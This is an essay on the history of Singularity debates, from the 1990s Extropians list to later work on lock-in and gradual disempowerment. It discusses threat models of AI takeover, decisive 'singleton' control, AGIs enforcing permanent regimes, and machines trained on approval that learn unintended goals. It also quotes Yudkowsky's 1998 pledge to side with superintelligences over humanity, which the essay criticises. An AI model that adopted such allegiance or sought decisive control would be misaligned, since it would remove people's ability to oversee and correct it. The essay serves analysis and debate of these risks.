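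Alexander prefers a suggestion that Bostrom makes only in passing, that people could set aside areas where utopia does not apply. A climber who fell into a crevasse there would really die. But she might change her mind as she lay injured and call for help, which raises the question of whether the law should allow areas where nobody would come. A machine could predict the results of each policy, but people would still have to decide which risks to let one another take. Alexander therefore counts politics among the activities that might keep their meaning. The sisters who both want their grandmother's ring would also need something like politics, since no increase in wealth or intelligence would give them two originals.

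Chosen difficulty is a poor substitute when other people would suffer for it. A firefighter who refused better equipment to make the work more interesting would be risking somebody else's life. Yudkowsky recognised that a safe world would take away the chance to be this useful, and told readers who wanted to save the world that they would never get a better opportunity than before the Singularity.

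People can also need one another without inventing obstacles. A girl may want her father to watch her school play. She can state this goal, and anyone can check whether he came, so it fits Vinge's description. But no machine can achieve it without him, because he is part of what she wants. The same is true of an apology from a particular friend. Such goals are an exception to the fear that no remaining problem would need a human. They might not fill a whole life, since parents now spend much of their time on things a machine could do just as well, such as cooking and earning money. They also depend on people continuing to want each other's company when machines may be more entertaining.

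Some readers of Alexander's review thought such a comfortable life would be degrading. In the comments on Astral Codex Ten, one compared minds designed never to feel purposeless with Nietzsche's "last man", who is happy because he no longer wants anything difficult. Others discussed the Culture, a rich and peaceful society in Iain M. Banks's novels, where superintelligent machines make nearly all the important decisions. Several thought its human citizens were essentially pets. A dog can have a happy life full of games, but its owner decides where it lives and whether it may have puppies.

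Bostrom avoids this objection by assuming that people control the machines, which Hanson doubts. In *Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson writes that creatures like us are quite unlikely to stay rich, at peace and in full control of such a world for long. He also expects its inhabitants to have very different values from Bostrom's, and notes that Bostrom has little to offer people who want honour or vast numbers of descendants. If Hanson is right about control, people could choose their own difficulties only as far as whoever ran the world allowed.

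## Whether the first superintelligence would fix the outcome

People's freedom to choose their own lives after a Singularity depends on who holds power and whether anyone could later take it away. In 1998 Yudkowsky expected superintelligences to hold power permanently, and he did not insist that they treat people kindly. In his comment for Hanson's symposium, he warned readers that his "first allegiance is to the Singularity, not humanity" and said he would side with "Them" if it came down to "Us or Them".

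Yudkowsky described the Singularity as a stage that every intelligent species reaches if it survives long enough. Each one passes through savagery, civilisation and science, and then creates minds greater than its own. Some destroy themselves first, through nuclear war or runaway nanotechnology. He wrote that about one species in a thousand is suited to a long delay before its Singularity, that ours is not, and that trying to become so would only make extinction more likely. He had no other species to observe, so these statements were guesses. If they were true, people could choose only between extinction and going ahead with the Singularity.

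### The interim goal

Yudkowsky's belief that the result would be good came from a theory of goals he had sketched in December 1996. In this theory, most goals serve other goals. For example, someone crosses a room only to fetch a tissue, and wants the tissue only to stop an itching nose. The chain usually ends in a drive that evolution supplied, or in something learned in childhood and never questioned, and Yudkowsky thought neither was a real justification. He called a goal that justified itself the Meaning of Life, and reasoned that if one existed, it would apply to every mind. Since he did not know what it was, he adopted the interim goal of creating minds that could find out.

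The full argument, as he made it over the next two years, went roughly as follows:

1. Either something is objectively worth doing or nothing is.
2. If nothing is, no action is better than any other, so this possibility gives no reason for or against building a superintelligence.
3. People can therefore act as if something is objectively worth doing, even though they don't know what it is.
4. A superintelligence would be better than people at finding out, and would act on what it found.
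5. So people should build one.

The argument does not require certainty that anything is objectively worth doing. Let *p* be the probability that something is, and suppose that building a superintelligence would then do *G* more good than not building one. If nothing is worth doing, building it makes no difference. The expected gain is *p* × *G* + (1 − *p*) × 0, which is positive for any *p* above zero, however small. Yudkowsky wrote in his 1998 analysis that the possibility of a meaningless life "cancels out".

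It cancels only because the argument leaves out a third possibility, that there is no objective good but people's lives and wishes still matter because they matter to people. A superintelligence might then have no reason to spare anyone, and people could lose a great deal if it were built. If this has probability *q* and the loss is *L*, the expected gain becomes *p* × *G* − *q* × *L*, which may well be negative. Anyone deciding whether to build the machine would have to estimate all four numbers.

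Yudkowsky acknowledged this possibility, writing that morality might be "arbitrary, observer-dependent" and come from evolution instead of logic. In that case he "could be suicidally wrong", although immortality and godhood might be worth the risk. He put the idea aside because he thought the truth is usually objective, and because he ranked even a hypothetical rational goal above an arbitrary one. But a mother who wants her children to survive need not accept that ranking, even if she has no proof that her goal is objectively right.

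Yudkowsky also assumed that superintelligences would obey the moral truth once they had found it. But knowing the moral truth doesn't guarantee obeying it, since a burglar can know that burglary is wrong. Events also could not prove Yudkowsky mistaken, because a kind outcome and a massacre would both confirm his view. If superintelligences exterminated people, he wrote, they would have reasons so compelling that their victims, given the same intelligence, would agree.

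Vinge replied that his great sympathy for Yudkowsky's comment was a reason to be careful with it. He noticed how powerful it was to claim that the Singularity was both a "Good Thing" and an "Inevitable Tide of Time". Many of the most successful ideologies, true or not, had combined the same two claims. Believers can tell people who doubt that the change will be good that resistance is pointless, and tell people who see no need to work for something inevitable that it is too good to delay.

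Vinge added that a development is sometimes both inevitable and good. But each claim needs its own evidence. Ageing has so far been inevitable, which doesn't make it good, and universal schooling was good but might never have happened. He advised people to compare events with the scenarios they had imagined and to take part as constructively as they could.

### Bostrom's track hypothesis

Bostrom also thought that the first superintelligence might settle the whole future, but he expected it to act on its builders' values instead of discovering better ones. His forecast that the world would settle into one of a few end states rested on four premises:

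1. The builders of the first superintelligence will decide its values unless they make a serious mistake.
2. It will not change its most fundamental values.
3. Its technology will enable it to arrange the world to suit them.
4. Only a few values are likely candidates, namely those that many of the most influential people hold at about the time it is built.

He called this the track hypothesis because events, once headed toward one of these end states, would continue until they reached it. By then, the superintelligence would have arranged all the matter within its reach to maximize one value, such as pleasure.

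Under this hypothesis, efforts to shape the future would matter almost entirely before the machine takes control. A campaign for kinder values might raise the chance of a kind future from 50 to 55 per cent while the machine is being designed. Once the machine is in control, that chance would be either nearly 0 or nearly 100 per cent, and the same campaign would achieve almost nothing. Even beforehand, most people would have little say. Bostrom based his forecast on the values of influential people, so a farmer in Bolivia could affect the outcome only by persuading some of them.

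To illustrate the claim that values last, Bostrom imagined a superintelligence that wanted to turn the universe into as many park benches as possible. He saw nothing implausible about such a mind, except that it was hard to see why anyone would build it. He thought the tendency to rebel against a stupid purpose and choose a worthy one was at most a fact about human psychology, though people tend to expect it of any sufficiently intelligent being. The bench-building mind would also have a reason to keep its purpose. It would judge any change to its values by the number of benches that would result, and a later self with other interests would build fewer.

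Bostrom treated a machine with unintended values as the exception, and this is the weakest part of his case. A machine could fill the universe with park benches even if nobody wanted that. Its builders might reward it during training for doing what they liked, and discover only later that it had learned to value something that merely coincided with their approval. The world would still settle into an end state, but nobody would have chosen it.

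A track could also lead to an open future. If the dominant value was that people should keep making their own decisions, the superintelligence would protect their power to decide and leave the results to them. Bostrom's picture of matter arranged to hold the maximum amount of something fits pleasure much better than it fits freedom, because free people may later want to arrange the matter differently. But under his hypothesis, they would have this freedom only because somebody had chosen it for them before the superintelligence took over.

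### Yudkowsky's change of mind

In 1998 Yudkowsky thought it almost impossible for a superintelligence to keep the values people gave it. He listed sixteen ways in which humans and superintelligences might share a world, drawn partly from science fiction. The last, "weird motivations", covered machines that kept arbitrary goals, perhaps even goals that people had programmed. He rated this possibility "very slightly plausible" and warned builders not to try it.

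Ten years later, he explained in a series of posts why he had been wrong. As a young man he had built his own code of ethics by thinking hard, and had concluded that a superintelligence must be supremely moral. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he traces the end of this belief to a science-fiction story he was trying to write in the early 2000s. The story featured a mindless device that produced a chosen outcome by constraining the events leading up to it.

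Yudkowsky had already compared human intelligence with natural selection, which produces eyes and wings without having goals. The imaginary device gave him another case, and he saw that each was a process that "squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible". An AI could do this with a model of which actions lead to which outcomes, and a ranking of those outcomes. Improving the model makes the AI better at achieving the outcomes it ranks highest, but doesn't change the ranking.

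He now saw that his 1997 design would have wiped out humanity for nothing. As far as it was coherent at all, he wrote, it would have turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, "computers without programs to run, stored energy without a use". The interim goal probably explains this. A machine preparing for a purpose it has not yet discovered will collect things useful for almost any purpose, and it has no reason to stop if it never discovers one.

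In 1998 he had recommended the interim goal as a safety measure. He argued that a machine with a fixed order such as "serve humans" might interpret "serve" as "exterminate", whereas a machine whose goals depended entirely on reasoning would become inert if the reasoning went wrong. He later said that the second machine would have kept acting even after its reasoning failed.

*The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* criticizes his own argument, which he reconstructed from memory and admitted he might not have remembered exactly. He had thought of value as a kind of substance that was absent from a meaningless life. But the cancelling works whenever all outcomes have the same value, whether 0 or 100, so it has nothing to do with meaninglessness. He had also assumed that a reason able to compel any mind would be what people mean by "right". He had never examined his own position as severely as he examined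 other people's. His new rule was stricter: "You don't build a superintelligence based on an interim understanding."

A commenter called Roko objected that some minds have no fixed ranking of outcomes, and that he had seen no evidence that minds which rewrite themselves end up with one. Yudkowsky agreed that human beings do not maximise a fixed measure. Bostrom's claim that values last may therefore not hold for a machine that also lacks a fixed ranking, because its values might change as people's do when they lose their faith or have a child. But such a change could as easily be for the worse, and people would have no more control over it than over the machine's original values.

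### Worlds with more than one power

Michael Nielsen questioned whether a superintelligence would take over. He used the term "Dominant AI" for a machine that seizes control of every area in which people think it important to be in charge. He considered this outcome far from certain, and called the alternative "Limited AI". He wrote that very intelligent beings may not want to run other people's lives, and gave the example of the physicist Richard Feynman, who never ran for president. Humans and bacteria could each be called dominant on Earth because they mostly need different things. Superintelligent machines might also occupy a niche that people hardly use, and people might benefit from them as they have from the *Penicillium* mould.

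Vinge liked the comparison with bacteria and suggested that superintelligences might prefer the surface of a neutron star, where they could process data faster. Unfortunately, he added, "second and third rate superhumans" might still be stuck on Earth. This matters because others still held the presidency even though Feynman had no interest in it. People would keep control only if every sufficiently powerful machine had no interest in taking it, or if something stopped the machines that did. Bacteria also have advantages that people lack, since many can double their numbers within an hour and they live almost everywhere.

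Yudkowsky's list includes a version of the neutron star scenario, which he called "leakage" and gave a moderate probability. If our universe is a poor place for superintelligences to live and is easy to leave, each new one might go immediately, perhaps leaving a few marvellous machines behind.

He gave a low probability to a stranger arrangement, the "Mortal/Singularity Compact", in which superintelligences everywhere would give a quintillionth of their capacity to the species that had created them. They would do this because about one species in a quintillion might be able to check, before creating its own superintelligence, how earlier ones had behaved. Under either arrangement, people could run their own affairs and debate their future. But this would depend on the tastes or calculations of other minds, and people could do little beforehand to bring it about.

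Anders Sandberg looked instead at what it would take for one owner to rule everybody else. People on the list often supposed that superintelligence or nanotechnology would be a "dominant technology", one that gives its first owner practically unlimited power. Sandberg thought that this required all of the following:

- No other technology can stop it, and neither can simple methods such as hiding and infiltration.
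- The owner is so far ahead that nobody else can develop anything similar.
- The owner can detect anyone who tries.
- The owner is clearly willing to use it, even if desperate groups might strike back irrationally.

Nuclear weapons did not meet these conditions. Only the United States had them in 1945, but the Soviet Union tested its own in 1949. Sandberg expected superintelligence to develop in the same way, with plenty of earlier research, rival groups and prototypes.

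Sandberg also described several forces that spread technology. People who sell knowledge still have it afterwards, so both sides gain. An advanced group can profit from trading with a less advanced one if each specialises in what it does comparatively well, and scientists publish much of what they learn. As knowledge grows, large projects need more kinds of specialist, which makes it hard for a small group to get far ahead in everything. He guessed that the smallest group able to keep developing technology indefinitely was somewhere between the population of a small nation and the entire world economy. But he recognised that early adopters of a useful technology are often in the best position to get the next one, which works against this spread.

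Which force is stronger depends partly on speed. Suppose a rival always stays exactly one year behind the leader:

| Capability doubles every | Leader's advantage over the rival |
|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.4 times |
| 1 year | 2 times |
| 3 months | 16 times |
| 1 month | 4,096 times |

A leader 1.4 times as capable as the next competitor has to negotiate, but one 4,096 times as capable may not have to. More's Surge would therefore be more likely than a hard takeoff to leave several powers in the world. AI also weakens Sandberg's point about specialists, because a company with one machine that can learn any profession can copy it and train the copies in a thousand different ones.

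Alexander Chislenko thought that keeping the future open would take deliberate effort. His ideal was "a free-market Society of Mind", in which many kinds of mind would pursue different goals and coordinate without force. He feared that the world might otherwise become a "lop-sided and fragile super-Borg", a reference to the *Star Trek* collective that absorbs everyone it meets. He thought people had a duty to develop the tools for a better future while it was still easy to influence, and he urged research into contracts, game theory, secure communication and new social institutions.

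In Chislenko's own model, the Hypereconomy, independent agents would exchange much fuller descriptions of value than a price. The price of a wood shows what somebody will pay for it, but not that a village depends on it to prevent floods. Other agents would coordinate these exchanges and settle who owned what, again without compulsion. He said his ideal world would need sophisticated safeguards but did not describe any, so it is unclear what would restrain a member strong enough to ignore the market.

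In the 1998 version of the movement's creed, More made openness a principle. Extropians seek "perpetual progress", or improvement without end, which rules out the kind of final state Bostrom predicted. They also defend an "open society", where people are free to criticise and experiment. More rejected the "static perfection of a utopia" in favour of an "extropia", "simply an open, evolving framework" where people could form whatever institutions they liked. A community could live by strict rules as long as its members were free to leave. He thought no group of experts could understand a whole society well enough to plan it, so many experiments at once would work better than a single design.

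More's creed also contains a good reply to Yudkowsky's comment of the same year. More wrote that "Faith breeds passivity" because it treats progress as "a gift bestowed on us by superior forces". Yudkowsky proposed to leave the question of what was good entirely to superior minds, though he was not passive about building a superintelligence.

However, More's principles describe what Extropians wanted without showing that they would get it. He opposed "dangerous concentrations of coercive power" and hoped to improve society by voluntary means. But a group about to develop a dominant technology might not give it up voluntarily. Any authority strong enough to force it to would also be a dangerous concentration of power, and More did not explain how an open society could protect itself from both.

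### Carrico's objection

Dale Carrico, who taught rhetoric at Berkeley, thought that transhumanists were trying to settle political questions without politics. In *Futurological Discourses and Posthuman Terrains* (2013), he distinguished "futurity" from "The Future". Futurity is the openness of the present, which exists because many different people share the world and disagree about what to do with it. "The Future" is a picture of one destination, onto which some people project their hopes and fears. If others accept that destination as inevitable, they no longer have a reason to argue about where the world should go.

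He held that progress is always towards some goal, and that people disagree about goals. Anyone who calls a new technique an enhancement should therefore have to say whom it enhances, for what purpose, and what they must give up for it. The training that makes someone a champion athlete may take years they could have spent on something better, and people can reasonably disagree about whether it was worth it.

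In *techniques of futurity against future*, a series of short messages, Carrico (2016) wrote that futurists in the 1950s had promised prosperity and leisure for all from automation. He argued that this did not happen because, without strong unions, the gains went mostly to the rich. He thought the futurists had mistaken a political problem for a technical one, and that AI enthusiasts were repeating the mistake. He placed his own hopes in "education, organization, legislation".

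This criticism fits Yudkowsky's 1998 comment very well. He presented the Singularity as the fate of every surviving species and left it to superintelligences to decide what was good, so people had no reason to discuss the matter among themselves. The criticism is less fair to Bostrom, who wanted people to think about which values they would build in. But he asked which values influential people were likely to hold, not who ought to choose. Chislenko and More were openly political, although Carrico disliked their movement's free-market politics.

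Carrico also wrote in 2013 that faster computers were no more likely to produce a superintelligent AI than a growing pile of abacuses, and in 2016 that no intelligent machine had ever existed. The machine proofs of 2026 count heavily against both statements. Anyone who trusted his forecast would have seen little need for a public debate about superintelligence. But his political argument is stronger if the forecast was wrong, because it matters more who decides what the machines are for as they get better.

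Carrico said he had no objection to democratic discussion of even the most extreme risks, but feared that experts would use such risks to justify more power for the police and the military. He expected future generations to keep reworking earlier decisions. If Bostrom was right, they might lose the ability to do so, and the discussion Carrico wanted would have to take place before the first superintelligence was built.

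### How a decision could become permanent

Recent work on lock-in, a state of the world that later people can no longer change, examines how such a deadline might arise without a machine seizing power. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill defines the term broadly. A feature of the world becomes locked in at a certain time if people had good reason to be uncertain about its long-run outcome before then, and have much less reason afterwards. Lock-in in this sense still allows a great deal of change. If China or the United States came to dominate the world, the winner's government might take many different forms over the centuries, but the contest could have decided much of what followed.

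Past rulers have never had lasting control because they died, could not determine what their successors would believe, and could not create institutions that reliably carried out their wishes. MacAskill argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do practically any mental task a person can, might remove all of these limits. A government that wanted a constitution to last for ever could proceed as follows:

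1. Train an AGI to understand the constitution and make enforcing it the AGI's goal.
2. Give it authority over the machines that serve as police and soldiers.
3. Store copies in several places, so that no accident or attack can destroy them all.
4. Reload the original from time to time to check whether later versions have drifted.

MacAskill compares the last step to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what the American Constitution meant. People would deliberately preserve their own values, including any mistakes in them, so the method does not depend on machines developing values of their own.

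A ruler might also escape death by copying his mind or training an AGI to imitate him. MacAskill imagines Stalin doing this and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. A later dictator might not need the police, because citizens designed to approve of the regime would never rebel. Democracies could do something similar with good intentions if parents could choose their children's moral opinions. If parents had been able to do this in 1700, many would have passed on their belief that slavery was acceptable.

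Even a temporary hold on power could become permanent, because a regime that can protect itself for a short time may use that time to find ways of lasting longer. MacAskill (2025), in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose a government has a 5 per cent chance of falling each year. If that risk stays constant, its chance of surviving a century is about 0.6 per cent, but if it halves the risk every ten years, its chance of never falling is about 36 per cent.

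None of this requires a single world government. Two countries could sign a treaty and have AGIs enforce it on both sides. Some such treaties would be welcome because they could prevent a war, but they become dangerous when nobody can revise them. Forethought's *better futures*, the series to which MacAskill's essay belongs, suggests keeping options open by preventing autocracy, governing the use of space, slowing the intelligence explosion and making explicitly temporary commitments. An agreement to divide the Moon could expire after thirty years, for instance, but a country that had become helpless by then would gain little from the right to renegotiate.

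MacAskill does not think permanence is certain. He expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in how good the long-term future could be, mostly through causes other than extinction or AI takeover. This is a personal estimate that nobody can test, and it leaves most of the variance in place. It still differs greatly from the usual assumption that the effects of present choices will fade over thousands of years.

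### Losing influence without a takeover

All of these methods involve somebody who wants to make an arrangement last. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control permanently even if nobody intended it and AI improved only step by step. Economies, governments and cultures serve human interests fairly well at present, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need people to do the work. In the United States, workers have received about 60 per cent of national income for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 per cent of the economy. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content.

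If machines do the work better and more cheaply, this reason disappears. Companies that keep human managers lose business to companies that don't. Young people stop training for jobs they expect machines to take, which makes it harder to do without the machines. A state funded by taxes on AI profits depends less on its citizens, and the companies that pay those taxes can spend some of their profits on influencing laws and public opinion. Each of these changes makes the others harder to reverse.

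Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *absolute* disempowerment, in which people can no longer afford necessities such as land and energy, from *relative* disempowerment, in which they may grow richer while losing control. Suppose all income goes to people at first, and then the economy grows by 30 per cent a year while human income grows by 5 per cent. After twenty years, human income is about 2.7 times what it was, but only 1.4 per cent of the total. Many people would feel that things were going well, even though almost all economic activity would serve somebody or something else.

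The argument is a problem for the optimists of 1998. Sandberg relied on the spread of technology to prevent one owner from ruling everyone, but if every firm has the same machines, every firm can replace its staff. In Chislenko's market, people would have influence only while they had something to trade. Max More expected superintelligences to move at the pace of the people and companies whose cooperation they needed, but that need would not protect people once superintelligences could get the same cooperation from other machines.

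*Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique of scenarios like this one, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled for a decade, people would have time to notice what they were losing. The scenario also assumes that people would fail to use the power they still had. They would start with the votes, the property and command of the armies, and pensioners already influence governments without working. States that depend on oil revenue are often less answerable to their citizens, as the argument would suggest, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil in 1969 and has remained one.

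Norway's example is encouraging mainly for countries that have strong institutions before the money arrives. Kulveit and colleagues admit that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process, and they do not show how likely the process is. They recommend finding ways to measure how much influence people have lost, because a gradual process has no launch date by which people know they must act. Some remedies will also become harder to obtain as the need for them grows. For example, a law giving every citizen a share of the income from machines would be easiest to pass while employers still need those citizens' labor.

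## What later thinking about an intelligence explosion took from these debates

Research on how to keep superintelligence from going permanently wrong grew partly out of an email list for people who wanted to reach the Singularity "as fast as possible". Yudkowsky (1999) announced this forum for "Singularitarians" in *LIST*. Members could discuss projects, money and publicity, but had to take debates about ethics, or whether a future was "desirable in principle", to the Extropians list. A little over two years later, Yudkowsky published a long technical work on how to make an AI benevolent.

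Influence is easiest to establish when an author cites a predecessor or develops his own earlier idea. Similarity is much weaker evidence. Yudkowsky's doubling series matches Ray Solomonoff's earlier one, but two people who knew that computers kept getting faster could have thought of it independently.

### From the Extropians list to LessWrong

Yudkowsky called the Extropians list the "original parent" of the new mailing list. He reported common complaints that its members talked too little about what to do now, that they lacked the resources to do anything, and that too many of the posts were poor. He therefore approved each new subscriber himself. Because the group had more brains than money, he expected to let in "any random millionaire" with a slight interest. The list appears to have opened on Sunday 11 April 1999, the date given in his covering message of 5 April. His charter gives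 the date as Sunday 11 March, and Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* repeats it, but 11 March was not a Sunday.

Goertzel wrote in September 2000 that discussions on this list had led to the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to Timelines Wiki, Brian Atkins, Sabine Stoeckel and Yudkowsky founded the institute on 27 July 2000 to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". By then, Yudkowsky also had another list, SL4, whose first message appeared that February. The name stood for Shock Level Four, the top of his scale for how startling people find ideas about the future, which ran from virtual reality near the bottom to the Singularity at the top. Relations with the older group remained friendly. *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST* (Yudkowsky, 2002) announced that the list would hold its first live chat on the Extropy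 Institute's server.

Four of the thirteen people who had commented on Vinge in 1998 were working on closely connected projects a decade later, linked by a university institute and two blogs. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and Anders Sandberg joined it. According to an archived Wikipedia article, *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, the institute sponsored the blog Overcoming Bias, where Hanson and Yudkowsky were the main writers from 2006 to 2009. They held their 2008 debate there. In February 2009 Yudkowsky started LessWrong, a community blog about clear thinking. In *everything-list and the Singularity*, Dai (2010) wrote that the Oxford institute also sponsored LessWrong and that Bostrom was on the Singularity Institute's advisory board.

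### Why the question changed

At the start of 2000, Yudkowsky was still mainly concerned with reaching the Singularity. In *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000), he described what he considered the first complete path to it and wrote, "I intend to spend my life making it real." He later added a note that founding the institute had made much of the plan obsolete.

A copy of another Wikipedia article, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (the institute's later name), says the institute was founded to speed up AI and turned to the risks in 2005. The word "Friendly" in its founding purpose shows that its concern about the risks began at least five years earlier. But the article is right that the founders wanted to build an AI, and their statement of purpose does not suggest that they might have to wait.

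By October 2000, Yudkowsky was already arguing about safety with Goertzel, who expected a friendly AI to become smarter slowly while working within the human economy. Yudkowsky hoped to persuade him that a very rapid rise was more likely, or at least that it made sense to "overdesign for that scenario". Goertzel could accept the second argument while still thinking a rapid rise unlikely. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) then distinguished the problem of creating such a mind from the question of "whether the creation of this mind will benefit the world".

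In 2001 he still regarded friendliness as a precaution. He recalls in *My Naturalistic Awakening* that he recommended it "just to be sure", and did not yet know whether a superintelligence could turn everything within reach into paperclips. He became convinced that it could when he changed his mind about how a superintelligence's goals work. So builders first had a reason to add safety to their plans, and later a reason not to build at all until they knew how to make the machine safe.

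The documents confirm the first stage, but the only evidence for the cause of the second is Yudkowsky's own account. He wrote it in 2008, when he could hardly bear to read his old work. He admitted that he was unsure of the order of events and that people who were there had already corrected him once.

In December 2004 Yudkowsky told the SL4 list that people's answers tend to change with the questions others keep asking them, even if those are the wrong questions. He wondered whether this had also contributed to his own old mistake of believing in the "inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences. This fits the quarrel of 1996, when most critics asked whether the Singularity would come or whether believing in it made people lazy. But it is only part of the explanation, because Damien Sullivan asked in the same week as those critics what human lives would be worth to the Powers, and Yudkowsky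 dismissed the question.

Speed became an issue again, this time because of competition between research groups. In the comments on Yudkowsky's *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later, argued that a group that solved safety before building a powerful machine would probably lose the race. He preferred to make the first such machine as safe as possible, whoever built it. Yudkowsky replied that researchers could not see what the problem required until they stopped thinking about their rivals.

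Suppose a careful group has a 5 per cent chance of finishing first, and its machine would have a 90 per cent chance of being safe. Hurrying would raise the first figure to 40 per cent and lower the second to 20 per cent. If every rival machine would be fatal, hurrying raises the chance of a safe outcome from 4.5 to 8 per cent. If rival machines have a 10 per cent chance of being safe, both policies give 14 per cent. Legg's argument therefore depends on how reckless the competition is. It also gives every group that considers itself the careful one a reason to hurry.

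Yudkowsky's priorities had changed in another way. In 1996 he put human intelligence enhancement first and AI last. A reader of the 2008 post quoted a message from December 2002 in which Yudkowsky said he would gladly share his ideas about enhancement if somebody offered at least a hundred million dollars a year. Nobody had, and computers kept improving, so he had specialised in AI. One reader joked that the blog, with its lessons on reasoning, was his enhancement project. There was some truth in this, because if people had to solve the problem of safety before the machines arrived, it mattered a great deal how well they could think.

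### One word, three schools

In 2000, Yudkowsky wrote to the programming magazine *Dr. Dobb's Journal* to correct how the word "Singularity" was being used. In the letter, which he reposted in July 2001, he explained that the word had first described a mathematical function going to infinity, then the centre of a black hole, then a breakdown in people's ability to understand the future. He said writers were now using it for infinities again.

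Yudkowsky (2007) divided the subject into three schools. Each has a modest core claim and a strong one. The core claims are that change is speeding up, that minds smarter than ours will make the future very strange, and that such minds could improve themselves. These support one another, but the strong claims conflict. He illustrated this by extending Moore's law to 2099. If computer speed doubles every two years from 2007, it doubles 46 times by then:

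| School | Strong claim | Computers in 2099 | Nearest idea from the 1990s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology follows smooth curves, so people can predict its dates | About 70 trillion times faster than in 2007 | Vinge's use of hardware trends to set dates |
| Event horizon | Nobody can predict what superhuman minds will do | Nobody can say | Bostrom's Unpredictability |
| Intelligence explosion | Each gain in intelligence causes, on average, more than one further gain of similar size | Near the physical limits long before 2099 | Yudkowsky's Transcend Point |

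The last row shows the clearest continuity, because Yudkowsky used the same threshold in 1998 and listed himself as an advocate of that school. He wrongly credited Vinge with coining the word "singularity", which Ulam had used in print in 1958.

He also rejected the Extropians' old definition of the Singularity as an inflexion point, saying that it was only a definition and led to no conclusions. This objection was too hasty, since anyone who knew that progress was about to slow down could draw many conclusions, including that there was more time to prepare.

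Yudkowsky's scheme has no separate school for transcension, another of Sandberg's three meanings, in which people become something beyond human. It includes brain-computer interfaces as a way of producing smarter minds, but does not address whether ordinary people would take part.

Yudkowsky and his colleagues later used Good's term increasingly often. He called his 2013 report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, and the Singularity Institute dropped "Singularity" from its name the same year. An essay on Read the Sequences, a site that collects his blog posts, describes him as discovering "the concept of intelligence explosion" in 1996, though he had written of the Singularity in his announcement to the list.

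*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, a later paper from Forethought, describes one type that needs only better software, one that also needs better chip designs, and one that needs more chip factories as well. Max More's point about the slowness of the physical world applies most strongly to the third.

### Chalmers and Bostrom

David Chalmers, a philosopher known for his work on consciousness, published *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* in 2010. He wrote that an invitation to the Singularity Institute's 2009 conference had spurred him to think further about the subject, and he quoted the doubling argument from Yudkowsky's 1996 essay. In this case the influence is certain. His own argument was much more cautious:

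1. There will be AI of at least human level.
2. If there is, there will be AI more intelligent than any human.
3. If there is, there will be AI far more intelligent than any human.
4. So there will be AI far more intelligent than any human.

Chalmers accepted that something could prevent each step of the argument, such as a disaster or a decision to stop. He allowed centuries for the first step and decades for each of the next two. Hanson had called timing the central issue in 1998, but Chalmers showed that much of the argument does not depend on it. If each of the first three steps has an 80 per cent chance of being right, given the ones before, the conclusion has at least a 51 per cent chance of being right.

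Chalmers also distinguished a speed explosion, in which machines think ever faster, from an intelligence explosion, in which they think ever better. This made Vinge's distinction between weakly and strongly superhuman minds more precise. Chalmers contrasted Kant's view that a more rational being would be more moral with Hume's view that reason does not determine goals. Yudkowsky and Bostrom had disagreed on much the same point in 1998.

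He then restored the possibility that the three schools had left out. He thought people might go extinct, live apart from the new minds, survive as their inferiors, or integrate with them by becoming superintelligent too. He preferred integration, since someone who chose it might go on solving important problems, though they would first have to change a great deal.

Bostrom avoided the word "singularity" in *Superintelligence* (2014) because it had too many meanings and millenarian connotations. Of the three claims he had separated in 1998, he kept two: that superintelligence would arrive and that change could be very fast. He built the book on his earlier view that people could partly foresee what would follow. He treated the speed of improvement as the effort applied divided by the difficulty of making progress, so doubling the effort doubles the speed if the difficulty stays the same,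 but leaves it unchanged if the difficulty also doubles.

The track hypothesis also survived in a new form. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom described how the first superintelligence might gain a decisive lead and form a "singleton", a single power with no effective rival. He had earlier treated a machine with unintended values as an exception, but he now argued that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any goal, and that this made disaster the likely result unless people solved the problem of control first. Much of the book is about how they might do so.

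Near the end of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggested that philosophers and mathematicians could leave some of their eternal questions to more capable successors. In the meantime, they should work on making sure that such successors would exist and be competent. Yudkowsky had proposed a similar division of labour in 1996, but he let the ethics of the Powers wait, whereas Bostrom thought the machine's goals had to be worked out beforehand.

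A hostile wiki article, *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, notes that Bostrom thanked Yudkowsky in the book and quoted him. After so many years of discussion, it is hard to tell who first had each idea. For example, at an online debate in January 2026, Sandberg and Yudkowsky each thought that he himself might have invented the paperclip machine that Bostrom made famous, according to Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026). Bostrom's published comment of 1998 contains the same idea, with park benches instead of paperclips.

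### Kurzweil and the merger

Outside these circles, most people learned about the Singularity from the inventor Ray Kurzweil. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted human-level AI around 2029 and a merger of people and computers around 2045. He regarded the merged intelligence as still human, so in his version people would remain the problem-solvers, with far more powerful minds.

Kurzweil had been forecasting the progress of computers since at least 1990, a year before the Extropians list began, so he did not get the method from its members. In 2000, however, Goertzel listed him among the movement's well-known names, and in 2006 he helped the Singularity Institute launch its annual conference. His merger resembles Vinge's intelligence amplification, but that does not show that he took the idea from Vinge. In 1999 "Singularitarian" meant someone working to bring the Singularity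 about, whereas Kurzweil used it for someone who understood the Singularity and had thought about what it implied for his or her own life.

Outsiders often treated the two lines of thought as one. In Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, the journalist John Horgan admits that a 2008 interview went badly because he had assumed Yudkowsky was a follower of Kurzweil.

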